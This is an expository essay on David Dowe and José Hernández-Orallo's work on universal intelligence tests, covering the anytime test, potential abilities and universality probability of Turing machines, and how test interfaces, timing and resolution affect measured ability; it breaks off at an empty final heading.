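# David L. Dowe on the limits of universal intelligence tests and on potential abilities

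## Why Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted one test for all agents

A universal intelligence test is a single test for every kind of agent, whether a person, an animal, a computer program, or a group of these. David L. Dowe, a computer scientist at Monash University in Australia, and José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain proposed such a test in 2010. Two of their later papers examine the limits of the idea. "On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom" (2013) concerns abilities that an agent does not yet have but could develop. "How universal can an intelligence test be?" (2014) covers agents that such a test might fail to assess.

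Both men came to the subject through data compression. Dowe got the idea from Chris Wallace, also of Monash, who introduced the Minimum Message Length principle with David Boulton in 1968. Suppose data is sent as a coded message in two parts, first a theory and then whatever the theory leaves unexplained. Under the principle, the best theory is the one that makes the whole message shortest. The message gets longer if the theory is too elaborate to state briefly or too crude to explain much of the data. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe the principle as a quantitative form of Ockham's razor and treat learning general rules from particular cases as perhaps the most important part of intelligence.

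### Agents, environments and complexity

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) introduces its setting with a chimpanzee. It faces three buttons and three cells, and one cell holds a ball. If the chimpanzee presses the button that matches the ball's cell, it gets a banana, and the ball then reappears in a random cell. The chimpanzee is the agent, which receives inputs and produces actions. The environment is the rule that places the ball and gives out bananas, the banana is the reward, and the task is to press the matching button. Nobody explains the task. A chimpanzee that works it out earns a banana every round, while one that presses at random earns one in about a third of the rounds. Psychologists already test small children and animals this way, and reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, uses the same method to train programs.

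To compare environments, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo needed a measure of how complex each one is. They used Kolmogorov complexity, from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a universal Turing machine. Such a machine is an abstract computer that can imitate any other computer when given the right program, much as a laptop can imitate a pocket calculator. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a very short program can print it by looping. A long record of coin tosses generally can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record. The choice of universal machine makes a limited difference, because one can imitate another with a translation program of fixed length, but that length can matter a good deal for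 very short programs. An environment that a computer can run is a program, so it also has a Kolmogorov complexity.

### IQ tests and a program of 960 lines

Psychologists already had intelligence tests that worked well on people, so an obvious option was to give those to machines. Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, proposed this in *A challenge to Watson* (2011), after IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. He offered to assemble a new battery of tests that would give any computer an actual IQ score, and argued that a computer would then face the same challenge as a person taking an IQ test. At the easier of his two proposed levels, programmers could supply data and add the algorithms for organising it afterwards. At the harder level, every algorithm had to be in place before the data arrived, and the machine had to organise the information for itself,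 as people do.

Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that someone already had. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and Dowe had published a Perl program of about 960 lines, with a list of 25,143 words. It was a third-year undergraduate project, a quarter of a semester's work. The program identified a question's type from its set phrasing and then applied a rule for that type, so a small change of format could make it fail. It could continue a series of numbers or letters by checking for patterns such as arithmetic and geometric progressions and Fibonacci series, and it could find a prefix or suffix that completed several words by trying the entries in its list. The 2012 reply adds series with a gap in the middle, which the 2003 paper lists as work still to do. The program could not handle number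 matrices, directions, comparisons, pictures, codes or "odd one out" questions. When it could not process a question with *n* options, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/*n* of a mark, the average score from guessing.

| Test | Program's score | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 | 100 |
| Eysenck tests 1 to 8 | 107.5, 107.5, 101, 103.25, 107.5, 95, 112.5, 110 | 90–110 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
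| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| I.Q. Test from Norway | 60 | 100 |
| Average of all twelve | 96.27 | 92–108 |

The program did well on questions that required mathematics or pattern recognition and badly on those that required general knowledge or an understanding of language. Its scores somewhat overstate its ability, because Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions into a format it could read, whereas an IQ test assumes that a person can read the questions. Still, this does little to justify using IQ tests to measure machines, since a program that used a few tricks scored within four points of 100 and nobody involved thought it was intelligent.

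Dowe and Hernández-Orallo granted that Detterman's colleagues could have put together a battery that the program would fail. They expected a better program to follow, then a harder battery, and so on. They compared this cycle to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors, which designers have to replace whenever programs learn to read them. Questions chosen because machines fail them measure the gap between people and the machines of a given year, and that gap may have little to do with intelligence.

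Their weightier objection is that machines have no reference population. An IQ score compares a person with other people, with the mean set at 100, but an "average machine" means nothing when a programmer can build any behaviour that a computer can produce. Test makers also rely on a population to grade questions, calling a question hard when few people answer it correctly. This doesn't work for machines, because one can write a program that fails the easy questions and solves the hard ones. The difficulty therefore has to be calculated from the question itself before anyone takes the test.

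Hernández-Orallo had tried this in 1998 with Neus Minaya-Collado. Their C-test consisted of letter series of calculated complexity. For example, *a, d, g, j*, which continues with *m*, has complexity 9, and *c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d*, which continues with *d*, has complexity 14. People's results agreed closely with their IQ scores. But Sanghi's small program could also do slightly better than people on the C-test, which the authors took as a serious setback for their own plan. A sound measure of difficulty was evidently not enough when the exercises were so narrow. Continuing a series requires prediction but no planning, because nothing the examinee does changes what comes next.

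Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's disagreement with Detterman was narrower than the title of their reply suggests. They agreed that IQ tests are more informative about a machine than chess or a quiz show, and they wanted to keep using IQ tests for people. They called for a universal test when the tester knows nothing about the examinee, perhaps not even whether it is a human or a machine.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

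Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, had meanwhile replaced series with environments in which the agent acts. They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent and μ an environment. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of μ in the sum. Each further bit of program length halves the weight, so simple environments count for most. This is Ockham's razor again, since an agent that acts on the simplest explanation of what it has seen will generally score well. Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue,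 IBM's chess computer. It excels in one environment of small weight and fails almost everywhere else, so it ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

This is about as broad as a definition can be, but it is no use for testing anyone, as Legg and Hutter largely admitted. No procedure can compute *K* for every object. The sum covers infinitely many environments, and the agent's life in each is infinite. The definition also ignores time, so an agent that takes a year over each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves immediately, and blind search through every possibility can count as intelligent.

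Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain why it isn't enough to take a finite sample of environments, limit the number of moves and replace *K* with a computable quantity. The weights drop so steeply that about sixteen environments, those of complexity 4 or less, would carry some 95% of the total, and many environments that simple give the same rewards whatever the agent does. Starting with complex environments also fails, because even a clever agent needs a long time to find the pattern in one and scores no better than chance until it does. A tester who doesn't know the agent can't choose the right level of complexity in advance.

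### The anytime test

The 2010 test therefore searches for the level as it runs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe first restrict the environments. At every point, the agent must have a choice of actions that lead to different amounts of reward within a set number of steps. Draughts fails this condition because in some positions every move loses. Scoring a loss after 45 moves above a loss after 25 would fix this. Rewards must also run from −1 to 1 and balance out, so that an agent acting at random has an expected reward of exactly 0. The chimpanzee's game fails this condition because random pressing earns bananas. A corrected version has two balls. The button for the white ball brings two bananas, the button for the black ball brings none, and the remaining button brings one. One banana counts as a reward of 0, so random pressing gains nothing on average.

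The authors measure an environment's complexity as the length of its program plus the logarithm of its longest response time over a fixed number of moves, a quantity that a computer can calculate. The test then goes as follows, where ξ is the level of complexity and τ is the time allowed in one environment.

1. Set ξ to 1 and τ to one microsecond.
2. Choose an environment with complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ that the agent has not met before. If none is left, raise ξ by 1 and look again.
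3. Let the agent act until τ runs out, and record its average reward *r*.
4. Change ξ to ξ + ξ*r*/2, make τ half as long again, and return to step 2.
5. Whenever the test stops, add up the recorded rewards and divide by the number of environments used.

An agent with a perfect reward at level 8 thus moves up to level 12, and one with the worst possible reward drops to level 4. The test starts small because the tester doesn't know how able or how fast the agent is, but this wastes little time. After 35 rounds, which together last under three seconds, τ has grown from a microsecond to more than a second. A human will have done nothing in most of those rounds and so scored 0 in them. These zeros stay in the average, so slowness lowers the score, and lowers it more the sooner the test ends. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give a second version for testers who want to leave speed out, which counts moves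 instead of seconds. An agent that does badly on the timed version and well on the other is slow but intelligent.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also looked for ways an agent could cheat. It could fail on purpose to get back to easy environments, but the level falls in proportion to the negative reward, which counts toward its score. It could also act at random until it got ahead by luck, then stop. To counter this, they multiply the number of rewards that count by the fraction of the time that had passed at the agent's last action. If an agent makes ten moves in the first half of its time and then stops, it gets credit for only the first five.

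The test gives a running average after every round, so the tester can stop at any time and have a score, which is rough at first and becomes more reliable with more rounds. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe compared the test to a random collection of video games, with short, easy games first and more time for harder ones. They called it the first general and feasible test of intelligence, though at that stage they could only hope it was feasible. They did not know how long a person or an ape would need for a good estimate, and the choice of universal machine still influenced which environments came up.

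Three years later, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were more guarded. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) calls the 2010 test "(supposedly) universal" and asks how universal any such test could be. In a trial of a simplified version, humans had not clearly outperformed learning programs. The algorithm also presupposes a tester who can show the agent something it perceives, recognise its actions and offer it something it wants. A banana works as a reward for a chimpanzee. For a swarm, a plant or a being the tester has not yet noticed, somebody would have to find an equivalent, and it was unclear whether one always exists.

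It was also unclear what a score implied about the agent's future. The test registers learning that happens while an environment lasts, but it scores the agent as it is today. Legg and Hutter had raised this problem in 2007 by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but makes mistakes that the adult knows to avoid. A low score for the child would be correct, but it would not show what the child could do after ten years of schooling, or how to measure that in advance.

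## What an agent can do and what it could learn to do

A six-year-old who has not learned to multiply gets zero on a multiplication test, and so does a pocket calculator without a multiplication key. The child will probably learn to multiply within a few years, but the calculator never will. In *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013) tried to describe this difference for agents of every kind. An agent's actual ability is what it can do now. A potential ability is one it could acquire, judged by how quickly and how probably it would do so.

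People judge animals and one another by what they could become. Many abilities appear only at a certain stage of development, and upbringing or training can speed up or spoil that development. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe saw no reason in principle for this to be different in the "machine kingdom", their name for all agents seen as computing systems. They thought a machine's potential would be more informative than its present abilities, but harder to measure.

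The agent that could learn a skill fastest isn't always the one most likely to learn it. Suppose a puppy has an even chance of learning a trick within a week and will otherwise never learn it, while an older dog needs three months but is almost certain to succeed. Which dog has more potential depends on how long the trainer can wait.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that psychologists have also used "potential intelligence" to mean the score a person could get on a test under better conditions. Someone who can read but takes a reading test without her glasses will score below her actual ability, and wearing them will fix her score without teaching her anything. A person who never learned to read needs lessons, and only that case involves potential in Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's sense.

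The distinction between actual and potential abilities is still a little awkward, because an ability is already a kind of potential. A sleeping chess player can play chess, although she isn't doing so. Hernández-Orallo (2017) grants this in *Cognitive Development and Potential*, a chapter of his book *The Measure of All Minds*, and then asks what happens if abilities themselves develop. A beginner, unlike the sleeping player, has to develop the ability before she can play.

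### Machines that compute and machines that interact

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo treat an ability as a class of tasks with a way of scoring them. Some machines only read a string of symbols, compute an answer and print it, as a sorting program does. Others interact, so each action can change what they receive next, as with the chimpanzee and its buttons. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2012) define potential for both kinds of machine in *Potential Properties of Turing Machines*.

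For a machine that only computes an output, one can think of the first part of the input as training and the rest as a test, because what the machine reads early changes how it processes what comes later. An interactive machine gets its training from a period of interaction with an environment, where its own actions partly determine what it encounters. Two copies of the same program could therefore develop differently because of one early choice, if that choice was partly random.

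The definitions also separate permanent potentials from temporal ones, which the 2012 report calls transitory. If the words have their ordinary meaning, a permanent potential is for an ability that the machine keeps once it has it, and a temporal potential is for one that it may later lose. For example, most people who learn to ride a bicycle can do it for life, but they may forget a language they learned at school.

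Hernández-Orallo and Dowe focus on two closely connected properties, intelligence and universality. Universality is the capacity of a universal Turing machine to imitate any other Turing machine.

### Training sequences

Barmpalias and Dowe (2012), in *Universality probability of a prefix-free machine*, give universality an exact definition. Their machines read strings of 0s and 1s. A machine *U* is universal if for every machine *M* there is some string *s* such that

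$$U(sx) = M(x) \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

Here *sx* is the string *s* followed by the string *x*. Once *U* has read *s*, it treats everything that follows exactly as *M* would. In the standard example, all the machines are in a numbered list, and *U* counts the 0s at the start of its input until it reaches a 1. If the input starts with 000001, *U* counts five 0s and acts as machine number 5 from then on.

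For any intelligent behaviour that a computer can produce, some machine *M* produces it, and because *U* is universal, some string *s* makes *U* behave like *M*. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call such a string a training sequence. Ray Solomonoff, one of the inventors of Kolmogorov complexity, had been writing about training sequences since 1962. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that a training sequence can make any universal Turing machine as intelligent as one wants. By the same reasoning, any universal Turing machine potentially has every other computable ability.

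The reasoning is correct, but it proves only that a suitable sequence exists, and that sequence may be extremely long. There are fewer than $2^n$ strings shorter than *n* bits, so at least one of any $2^n$ different behaviours needs a training sequence of *n* bits or more. An ability that involves a lot of detailed knowledge will generally need a sequence that contains most of that knowledge, unless the machine already has it built in.

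Somebody also has to know the string that makes *U* intelligent, and a trainer who could write it down would already have an intelligent program, or at least a recipe for one. If the only suitable string had 1,000 bits, 1,000 coin tosses would produce it with probability $2^{-1000}$. Finding the string this way is logically possible, but it would add almost nothing to the agent's potential under a definition that depends on how quickly and how probably the agent becomes intelligent.

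*U* also may not have learned anything, since loading a program seems more like giving someone a new brain than teaching them. The string 000001 only selects machine number 5 from a list and teaches *U* nothing about what that machine does. By contrast, a child who has heard "walked" and "jumped" and then says "goed" has learned a rule from examples without being told it, even though the rule doesn't apply to "go".

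This objection works against the crudest training sequences, but it doesn't refute the argument. The program that *s* loads could itself learn rules from examples. Human education also involves some loading, since a recipe or a procedure for long division spells out every step. Loading and teaching seem to differ in degree. The less a lesson spells out, the more the learner must already contain, and a bare universal machine contains very little.

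Hernández-Orallo returned to the question in 2017 with an added condition, asking whether a universal Turing machine could acquire any ability if it were properly "educated" and speed were ignored. He asked the same about people, who are universal machines "in a way", and remarked that a positive answer would be comforting, at least in theory. But potential ability also depends on speed. A person with enough pencils and paper can carry out any program by hand, but a program that takes a laptop one second may need a billion steps, which would take a person almost 32 years without sleep at one step per second.

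### Wallace's guess

Unlike intelligence, universality cannot be acquired by reading. If a machine *U* became universal after reading some string, it must have been universal beforehand, because one could put that string at the front of every program. A machine can lose universality, but by the same reasoning it will never regain it.

Barmpalias and Dowe report that Chris Wallace, Dowe's colleague at Monash, suspected that as an individual accumulates information, "with probability 1 he eventually loses 'universality'". The idea has some appeal, since people do seem to get more set in their ways as they learn more, and every bit that a machine reads rules out some of the things it might have become.

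To test Wallace's guess, Barmpalias and Dowe considered a prefix-free machine. The input bits themselves determine where such a machine's input ends, so once it has halted on a string, any later bits have no effect. If the machine is fed an endless series of fair coin tosses, its universality probability, $P_U$, is the probability that it remains able to imitate every other machine after every toss. Wallace guessed that $P_U$ is always 0.

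$P_U$ is below 1 because a universal machine has to imitate machines that halt, so it must halt on some inputs. If it halts on 0110, for example, it halts on every series that starts with those four bits, which is one random series in sixteen.

The harder part was to prove that $P_U$ is above 0. Barmpalias and Dowe did it by building a universal machine *V* that keeps its universality reasonably often. Think of the input as a route along a road that forks at every bit. They placed exits along the road, each leading to a complete copy of a universal machine. At step *n*, they took every route of *n* bits that had not yet gone through an exit and placed a new exit somewhere ahead of it, at least 2*n* + 2 bits from the start. There are at most $2^n$ such routes, and a random series passes through any particular exit with probability at most $2^{-(2n+2)}$. The probability of passing through any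 exit at all is therefore at most

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} 2^n \cdot 2^{-(2n+2)} = \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots = \tfrac12.$$

So at least half of all random series never go through an exit. But an exit can still be reached from every point along these series, and so for any machine, some continuation would make *V* imitate it. *V* therefore stays universal forever on these series, and $P_V$ is at least ½.

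The result extends to every other universal prefix-free machine *U*, because some string *s* makes *U* act as *V*. A random series begins with *s* with probability $2^{-|s|}$, where |*s*| is the length of *s*, and from then on *U* has the same chance as *V*. If *s* is ten bits long, $P_U$ is at least 1/2048. The probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every universal prefix-free machine, which refuted Wallace's guess.

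It can lie almost anywhere in between. Take a machine *W* that fails for good if its first bit is 0 and otherwise acts as *V* on the remaining bits. *W* is still universal, since a 1 in front of any program for *V* makes it work on *W*. But half of all random series ruin it immediately. If $P_V$ is 0.8, then

$$P_W = \tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 0.8 = 0.4.$$

Requiring another 1 would lower the figure to 0.2, and each further 1 would bring it closer to 0. Moving the exits further away would raise it. Ten more bits before each exit would reduce the chance of ever meeting one to at most 1/2048. So two machines can both be universal, and therefore have the same potential abilities as far as the training-sequence argument goes, even though one almost always keeps its universality and the other almost always loses it.

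It is unclear how far this result applies to people, who can answer a question and go on learning. A prefix-free machine loses its universality when it halts to give an answer, so only a machine that never halts can stay universal forever. Wallace's remark was about individuals who accumulate information, and the theorem settles only the version that he and his colleagues could state mathematically.

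Even in mathematics, Wallace was right on some readings. Barmpalias and Dowe also consider a looser definition, under which a machine is universal if it can produce any output that another machine can, using a program at most a fixed number of bits longer. They describe one such machine that can print only strings of even length if its first input bit is 0, and only strings of odd length if it is 1, so it loses this weaker universality at the first bit in either case. And if "typical" is defined by topology instead of probability, the typical input eventually destroys universality on every machine.

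The exact probability also cannot be calculated. Barmpalias and Dowe proved that the digits of $P_U$ are so random that no program could compute them, even if it could look up whether any given program halts. Running *U* and noting the strings on which it halts gives an upper limit. This result covers only one property of one class of abstract machines, but it is a rare case in which somebody has defined a potential precisely enough to prove anything about it.

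### What surroundings do to potential

Fair coin tosses are an unusual environment for an agent, and *W*'s chance of staying universal changes if the bits it receives are distributed differently. If the first bit is a 1 nine times out of ten and the later bits are still fair tosses, the probability that *W* stays universal rises from 0.4 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the first bit is always 1, the probability is 0.8, and if the first bit is always 0, it is zero. The machine is the same in every case, and only the distribution of environments changes, meaning which environments an agent might find itself in and how probable each one is.

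Hernández-Orallo and Dowe stress this dependence in their 2013 paper. A statement that an agent would probably acquire an ability is incomplete unless it specifies which environments the agent is likely to encounter. Legg and Hutter's weighting is one choice, but it favours simple environments and so gives little weight to one that delivers a long and specific lesson. A distribution of schools would give such environments much more weight, and the same agent would be assigned more potential, though neither figure would be the true one.

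This makes comparisons between agents awkward. A child's potential for arithmetic is high in a place with schools and much lower in a place where nobody counts past ten. Anyone comparing that child with a computer program has to decide what counts as a school for the program, and a generous choice can settle the result before any testing starts.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also apply the idea of potential to environments, at different levels. One can hold the agent fixed and ask which environments would bring out an ability, how fast, and how reliably. For *W*, an environment that starts with a 1 is better than one that starts with a 0. But an environment that is good for one agent may be bad for another. Barmpalias and Dowe show that for any endless series that a computer can generate, such as all 0s or the binary digits of π, one universal machine stays universal on it and another does not.

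### Measuring potential

Finding out how likely an agent is to acquire an ability would require observing how it develops in many different environments. This is impossible with a person, who has only one childhood. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest ways to measure potential, and they consider this harder than measuring what a machine can do now, which is already difficult.

Potential abilities are easier to estimate in programs, because a tester can often copy a program or return it to its original state. A tester could draw a thousand environments from the chosen distribution, put a fresh copy of the program in each, and test every copy at regular intervals. The share of copies that had acquired the ability by a given time would estimate the probability to within about three percentage points, and the test results over time would show how quickly the copies acquired it. This would be expensive,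 and it would almost certainly miss an outcome that occurs in only one copy in a million. It also couldn't prove that an ability was out of reach, because a copy that had failed so far might succeed after the test ended.

A less demanding method is to follow a single agent. Psychologists give the same people several tests at different ages and learn about their development from how the scores change. In *A computational analysis of general intelligence tests for evaluating cognitive development*, Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2017) considered whether this would also work for artificial systems. Hernández-Orallo, one of those colleagues, had argued in his chapter that it is short-sighted to treat subjects as if they never changed, and that evaluating development would be key to understanding how agents build one skill on another. Repeated tests show how an agent has developed along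 one path but give no direct evidence about the paths it did not take, so they measure only part of its potential.

### Whether to build in ability or potential

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe briefly discuss whether designers should make machines intelligent or potentially intelligent. Sanghi's IQ program is an extreme case of built-in ability. Its rules were fixed, so it would not have improved after a million more questions. At the other extreme, a universal machine with an empty memory has the potential for every computable ability but cannot yet show any of them.

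In 1950, Alan Turing suggested programming a machine with a mind like a child's and then educating it. With this approach, the designers don't have to foresee every task. But they need to educate the machine well as well as design it well, and a poor education could leave it less able than a machine with fixed rules. They also give up some control, since what the machine learns to do depends partly on what it happens to encounter.

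## How the interface changes what a test finds

A tester can find an agent's ability only if the agent has some way to show it, whether the ability was built in or learned. Kate Allatt once had locked-in syndrome, in which a person is conscious but almost completely paralysed. People assumed that she was in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. People assumed the same of Scott Routley until MRI scans showed that he could hear yes-or-no questions and answer them by imagining things. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also discuss the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was well known to be intelligent but would have done badly on a conventional test because he could answer only slowly and by unusual means. An agent's actual ability can therefore be high when its demonstrated ability, the part that shows in its score, is close to zero.

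The cases come from *On the universality of cognitive tests*, a May 2013 preprint that appears to be an earlier version of *How universal can an intelligence test be?* (2014). The overall argument seems to be the same: both abstracts discuss how far a universal test can go in terms of subjects, interfaces and resolution, and the conclusion in both is that the test has to adapt to the agent. But the preprint's abstract presents one formula as a main contribution, and the 2014 abstract doesn't mention it. The model below is the preprint's, and some details may differ in the published version.

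### One task, many interfaces

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo divide a test into a task and an interface. The task is the abstract problem and a way of scoring it. The interface is how the agent receives the problem and how the tester reads the agent's answers. In a universal test, the task stays the same for every agent and only the interface changes. To test whether an agent can pick the larger of two numbers, a tester could show a person two numerals, give a deaf-blind person two series of taps on the hand, and send a program two integers.

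The tester has to define the task first and then look for interfaces. Researchers in animal cognition have worked this way with grammars. They start from mathematically defined types of grammar, then devise ways to find out which types an animal such as a songbird can recognise. When a test covers only a few species, its task and interface are easy to confuse. A chimpanzee that can't open a puzzle box may not understand the puzzle, or the latch may be too small for its fingers.

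Finding a good interface can take a lot of work. In zoos and aquariums, researchers usually interview the keepers to decide which kinds of interaction and reward suit each animal. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo blame many past failures on interfaces designed with humans in mind. They add that an interface can also be biased against humans, since a person who has to work with sequences of bits is no better off than an animal taking a test made for people.

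### What makes an interface fair

Their rule is that an interface may neither add nor hide information about the task. If one version of a maze marks the way out and another doesn't, the two versions test different things. They suggest that a bijection could express this rule mathematically. It would pair each state of the task with exactly one presentation, and vice versa, so that the original state could always be recovered.

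It is not enough for an interface to preserve all the information in a task. Suppose the agent has to sort the list 3, 1, 2. An interface could present it as the sorted list 1, 2, 3, with a note that the 1 was originally second, the 2 third and the 3 first. Anyone could reconstruct the original list from this, but the agent now only has to copy the sorted list.

Encryption has the opposite effect. If the interface encrypts every list with a secret key, the mapping is still one-to-one, so no information is lost, but an agent without the key sees what looks like random symbols. With a 128-bit key, an agent that tried a billion keys a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

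Dowe and Hernández-Orallo saw part of this difficulty. They write that a bijection may take computation to apply, so the mapping needs other constraints, but they don't say which. One obvious constraint is that converting between the task and its presentation should be easy. Decryption is quick for anyone who has the key, so this constraint rules out encryption only if it counts the work required of an agent without the key. It also allows the sorted list, since sorting three numbers is easy. The limit would have to be relative to the task, so that the conversion does only a small share of the work that the test is meant to measure.

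Which interface is easiest depends on the agent. A computer can easily add 1100100 and 11001 in binary, while most people would much rather see 100 + 25. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give an example from their own project, where the same exercise could appear as a string of characters or as a row of coloured squares. Converting one to the other takes little computation, but they say that people would typically score much better with the squares. A fairness rule can exclude some interfaces, but it doesn't determine which of the rest to use. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo look for the one with which the agent does best.

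### Timing and resolution

No test could try every physical arrangement of cages, cups, ropes and screens. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore fix the milieu (the channel that carries the test, such as a screen or a sound signal) and vary only the configuration, which consists of the timing and the resolution.

Timing has two parts. Working time is how long the agent has to respond, including the time needed to carry out the response. Exposure time is how long the information stays available. When a teacher reads out a sum and waits a minute for the answer, the working time is a minute but the exposure time is only a few seconds. Someone who is still learning the language may fail because the teacher spoke too fast, in which case a longer wait won't help. The anytime test of 2010 adjusts only working time.

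Resolution is the level of detail at which a signal carries information. Dolphins communicate with whistles and locate objects by the echoes of their clicks, and both sounds appear in the same signal at different resolutions. A recording that was too coarse would lose the clicks. A test can fail in the same way if the agent perceives the signal but misses the details that matter. Detecting the signal and solving the task are also separate abilities. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that we learn little about some of the higher-level things an agent can do with letters from its ability to read distorted ones in a CAPTCHA.

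If a test is meant to measure speed, as a reaction-time test is, the tester can't simply allow more time. But if the test is meant to show whether an agent can sort numbers at all, a time limit too short for that agent makes the result meaningless. Some researchers now attribute a form of cognition to plants, which react much more slowly than animals, and every plant would probably score zero on a test with a one-minute limit.

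### Ayumu and the numerals

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo cite Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University, to show that some animals need less exposure time than people. They report that he can note the positions of the numerals 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds. The experiment they cite does not support that figure. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes a timed task with five numerals, shown for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, and a task with up to nine numerals, which stayed visible until the chimpanzee touched the first one. The technology website Gizmodo also gives nine numerals and 60 milliseconds in an article about a video of Ayumu, so the figure may have come from press coverage.

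In the timed task, five numerals appeared at scattered places on a touch screen and then turned into white squares. The subject had to touch the squares in ascending order of the hidden numerals. Inoue and Matsuzawa compared Ayumu, his mother Ai and nine university students. The shortest exposure, 210 milliseconds, was too brief for eye movements to scan the screen. At that exposure, Ayumu answered correctly about 79% of the time and the students about 40%, according to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*. Inoue and Matsuzawa found significant differences between Ayumu and the students at 430 and 210 milliseconds but reported none at 650. A tester who used only the 650-millisecond exposure would have had little reason to think that Ayumu was exceptional.

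But Ayumu also had far more practice. He had worked with numerals on a touch screen since he was four, and in the timed task each chimpanzee did ten sessions of 50 trials while each student did one. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, had two people practice the same task until their accuracy matched Ayumu's. This shows that humans can reach that level, but two people are too few to show how many would.

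Matsuzawa reports in *Primate Memory* (2021) that people improved with practice but that nobody had ever matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals. His report concerns both speed and accuracy on the task in which the numerals disappear at the first touch, so it doesn't contradict Silberberg and Kearns. People can typically do that task if they first spend ten to twenty seconds memorising the positions.

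So Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's point holds in a weaker form. People who are new to the task need a longer exposure than Ayumu did, but practice can remove much of the difference, so a tester can't use one exposure time for every member of a species.

### Looking for the best configuration

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo turn an ordinary test into a more universal one with a formula that works in two steps:

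$$L(\theta) = \lim_{\tau \to \infty} \Upsilon(\pi, M, \theta, \tau)$$

$$U(\pi, M, \Theta) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} L(\theta)$$

π is the agent, and *M* is the class of tasks that defines the ability, together with each task's probability. Θ is the set of configurations the tester is willing to use, and θ is one of them. τ is the time spent on testing. Υ is the agent's score on the ordinary test, which no longer has to be Legg and Hutter's measure. *L*(θ) is the value this score approaches as testing at configuration θ goes on without end. The "max" picks out the highest of these values, and *U* is the agent's score on the more universal test.

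Υ has to combine scores on many tasks into one number. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, lists three common ways to do this: taking the worst score, the best score, or an average weighted by each task's probability. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention the weighted average and, as an alternative, a score based on how difficult the tasks are.

With a weighted average, it matters whether the configuration is chosen before or after averaging over tasks. Suppose *M* contains two equally probable tasks. An agent scores 100 and 40 on them at one configuration, and 40 and 100 at another. It averages 70 at either configuration, so *U* is 70. Choosing the best configuration separately for each task would give it 100, but then the choice could reveal to the agent which task it was facing, and the interface would be adding information.

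The formula can reverse a ranking. Here are invented scores for two agents on the same tasks:

| Configuration | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Short exposure, fine detail | 70 | 40 |
| Long exposure, fine detail | 72 | 55 |
| Long exposure, coarse detail | 60 | 85 |

If a standard test uses the first configuration, A wins by 30 points. When each agent is tested at its best configuration, B wins 85 to 72. Agent B could solve the problem all along but had trouble with the fine detail. Without the third configuration, A would still have won, 72 to 55. The ranking therefore depends on which configurations the tester includes in Θ. If quick perception is part of the ability being tested, Θ should not include the long exposures.

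Nobody can test an agent forever at every configuration, so Dowe and Hernández-Orallo outline a procedure that searches for a good one:

1. Start with an empty history *H*.
2. Choose a task μ from *M*, a configuration θ from Θ and a time slot τ, taking *H* into account.
3. Test the agent on μ at θ for the time τ, and store the result *R*.
4. Add τ, μ, θ and *R* to *H*.
5. Go back to step 2.

After a good result, the tester would normally keep the configuration and try a harder task. A bad result is harder to interpret. If an agent fails to sort five numbers shown for a tenth of a second, the tester can show it three numbers for the same time or five numbers for longer. If it sorts the three numbers, the configuration works at least for short lists. If it still fails, the tester knows little more than before and may have to change the resolution as well.

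Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recommend starting with configurations that take little time and trying as many resolutions as possible before moving on to slower ones. But they don't give an exact rule for the second step, so their test is an outline that a tester would have to complete before running it. The search could also be very long. Ten working times, ten exposure times and ten resolutions make 1,000 configurations, and spending one minute on each of 20 tasks at every configuration would take about two weeks nonstop. They remark that researchers in animal cognition already do this search by hand, and that in the hardest cases it may take them decades. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Universal Tests*, was still asking how a tester could determine an appropriate interface.

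### Twenty people and a learning program

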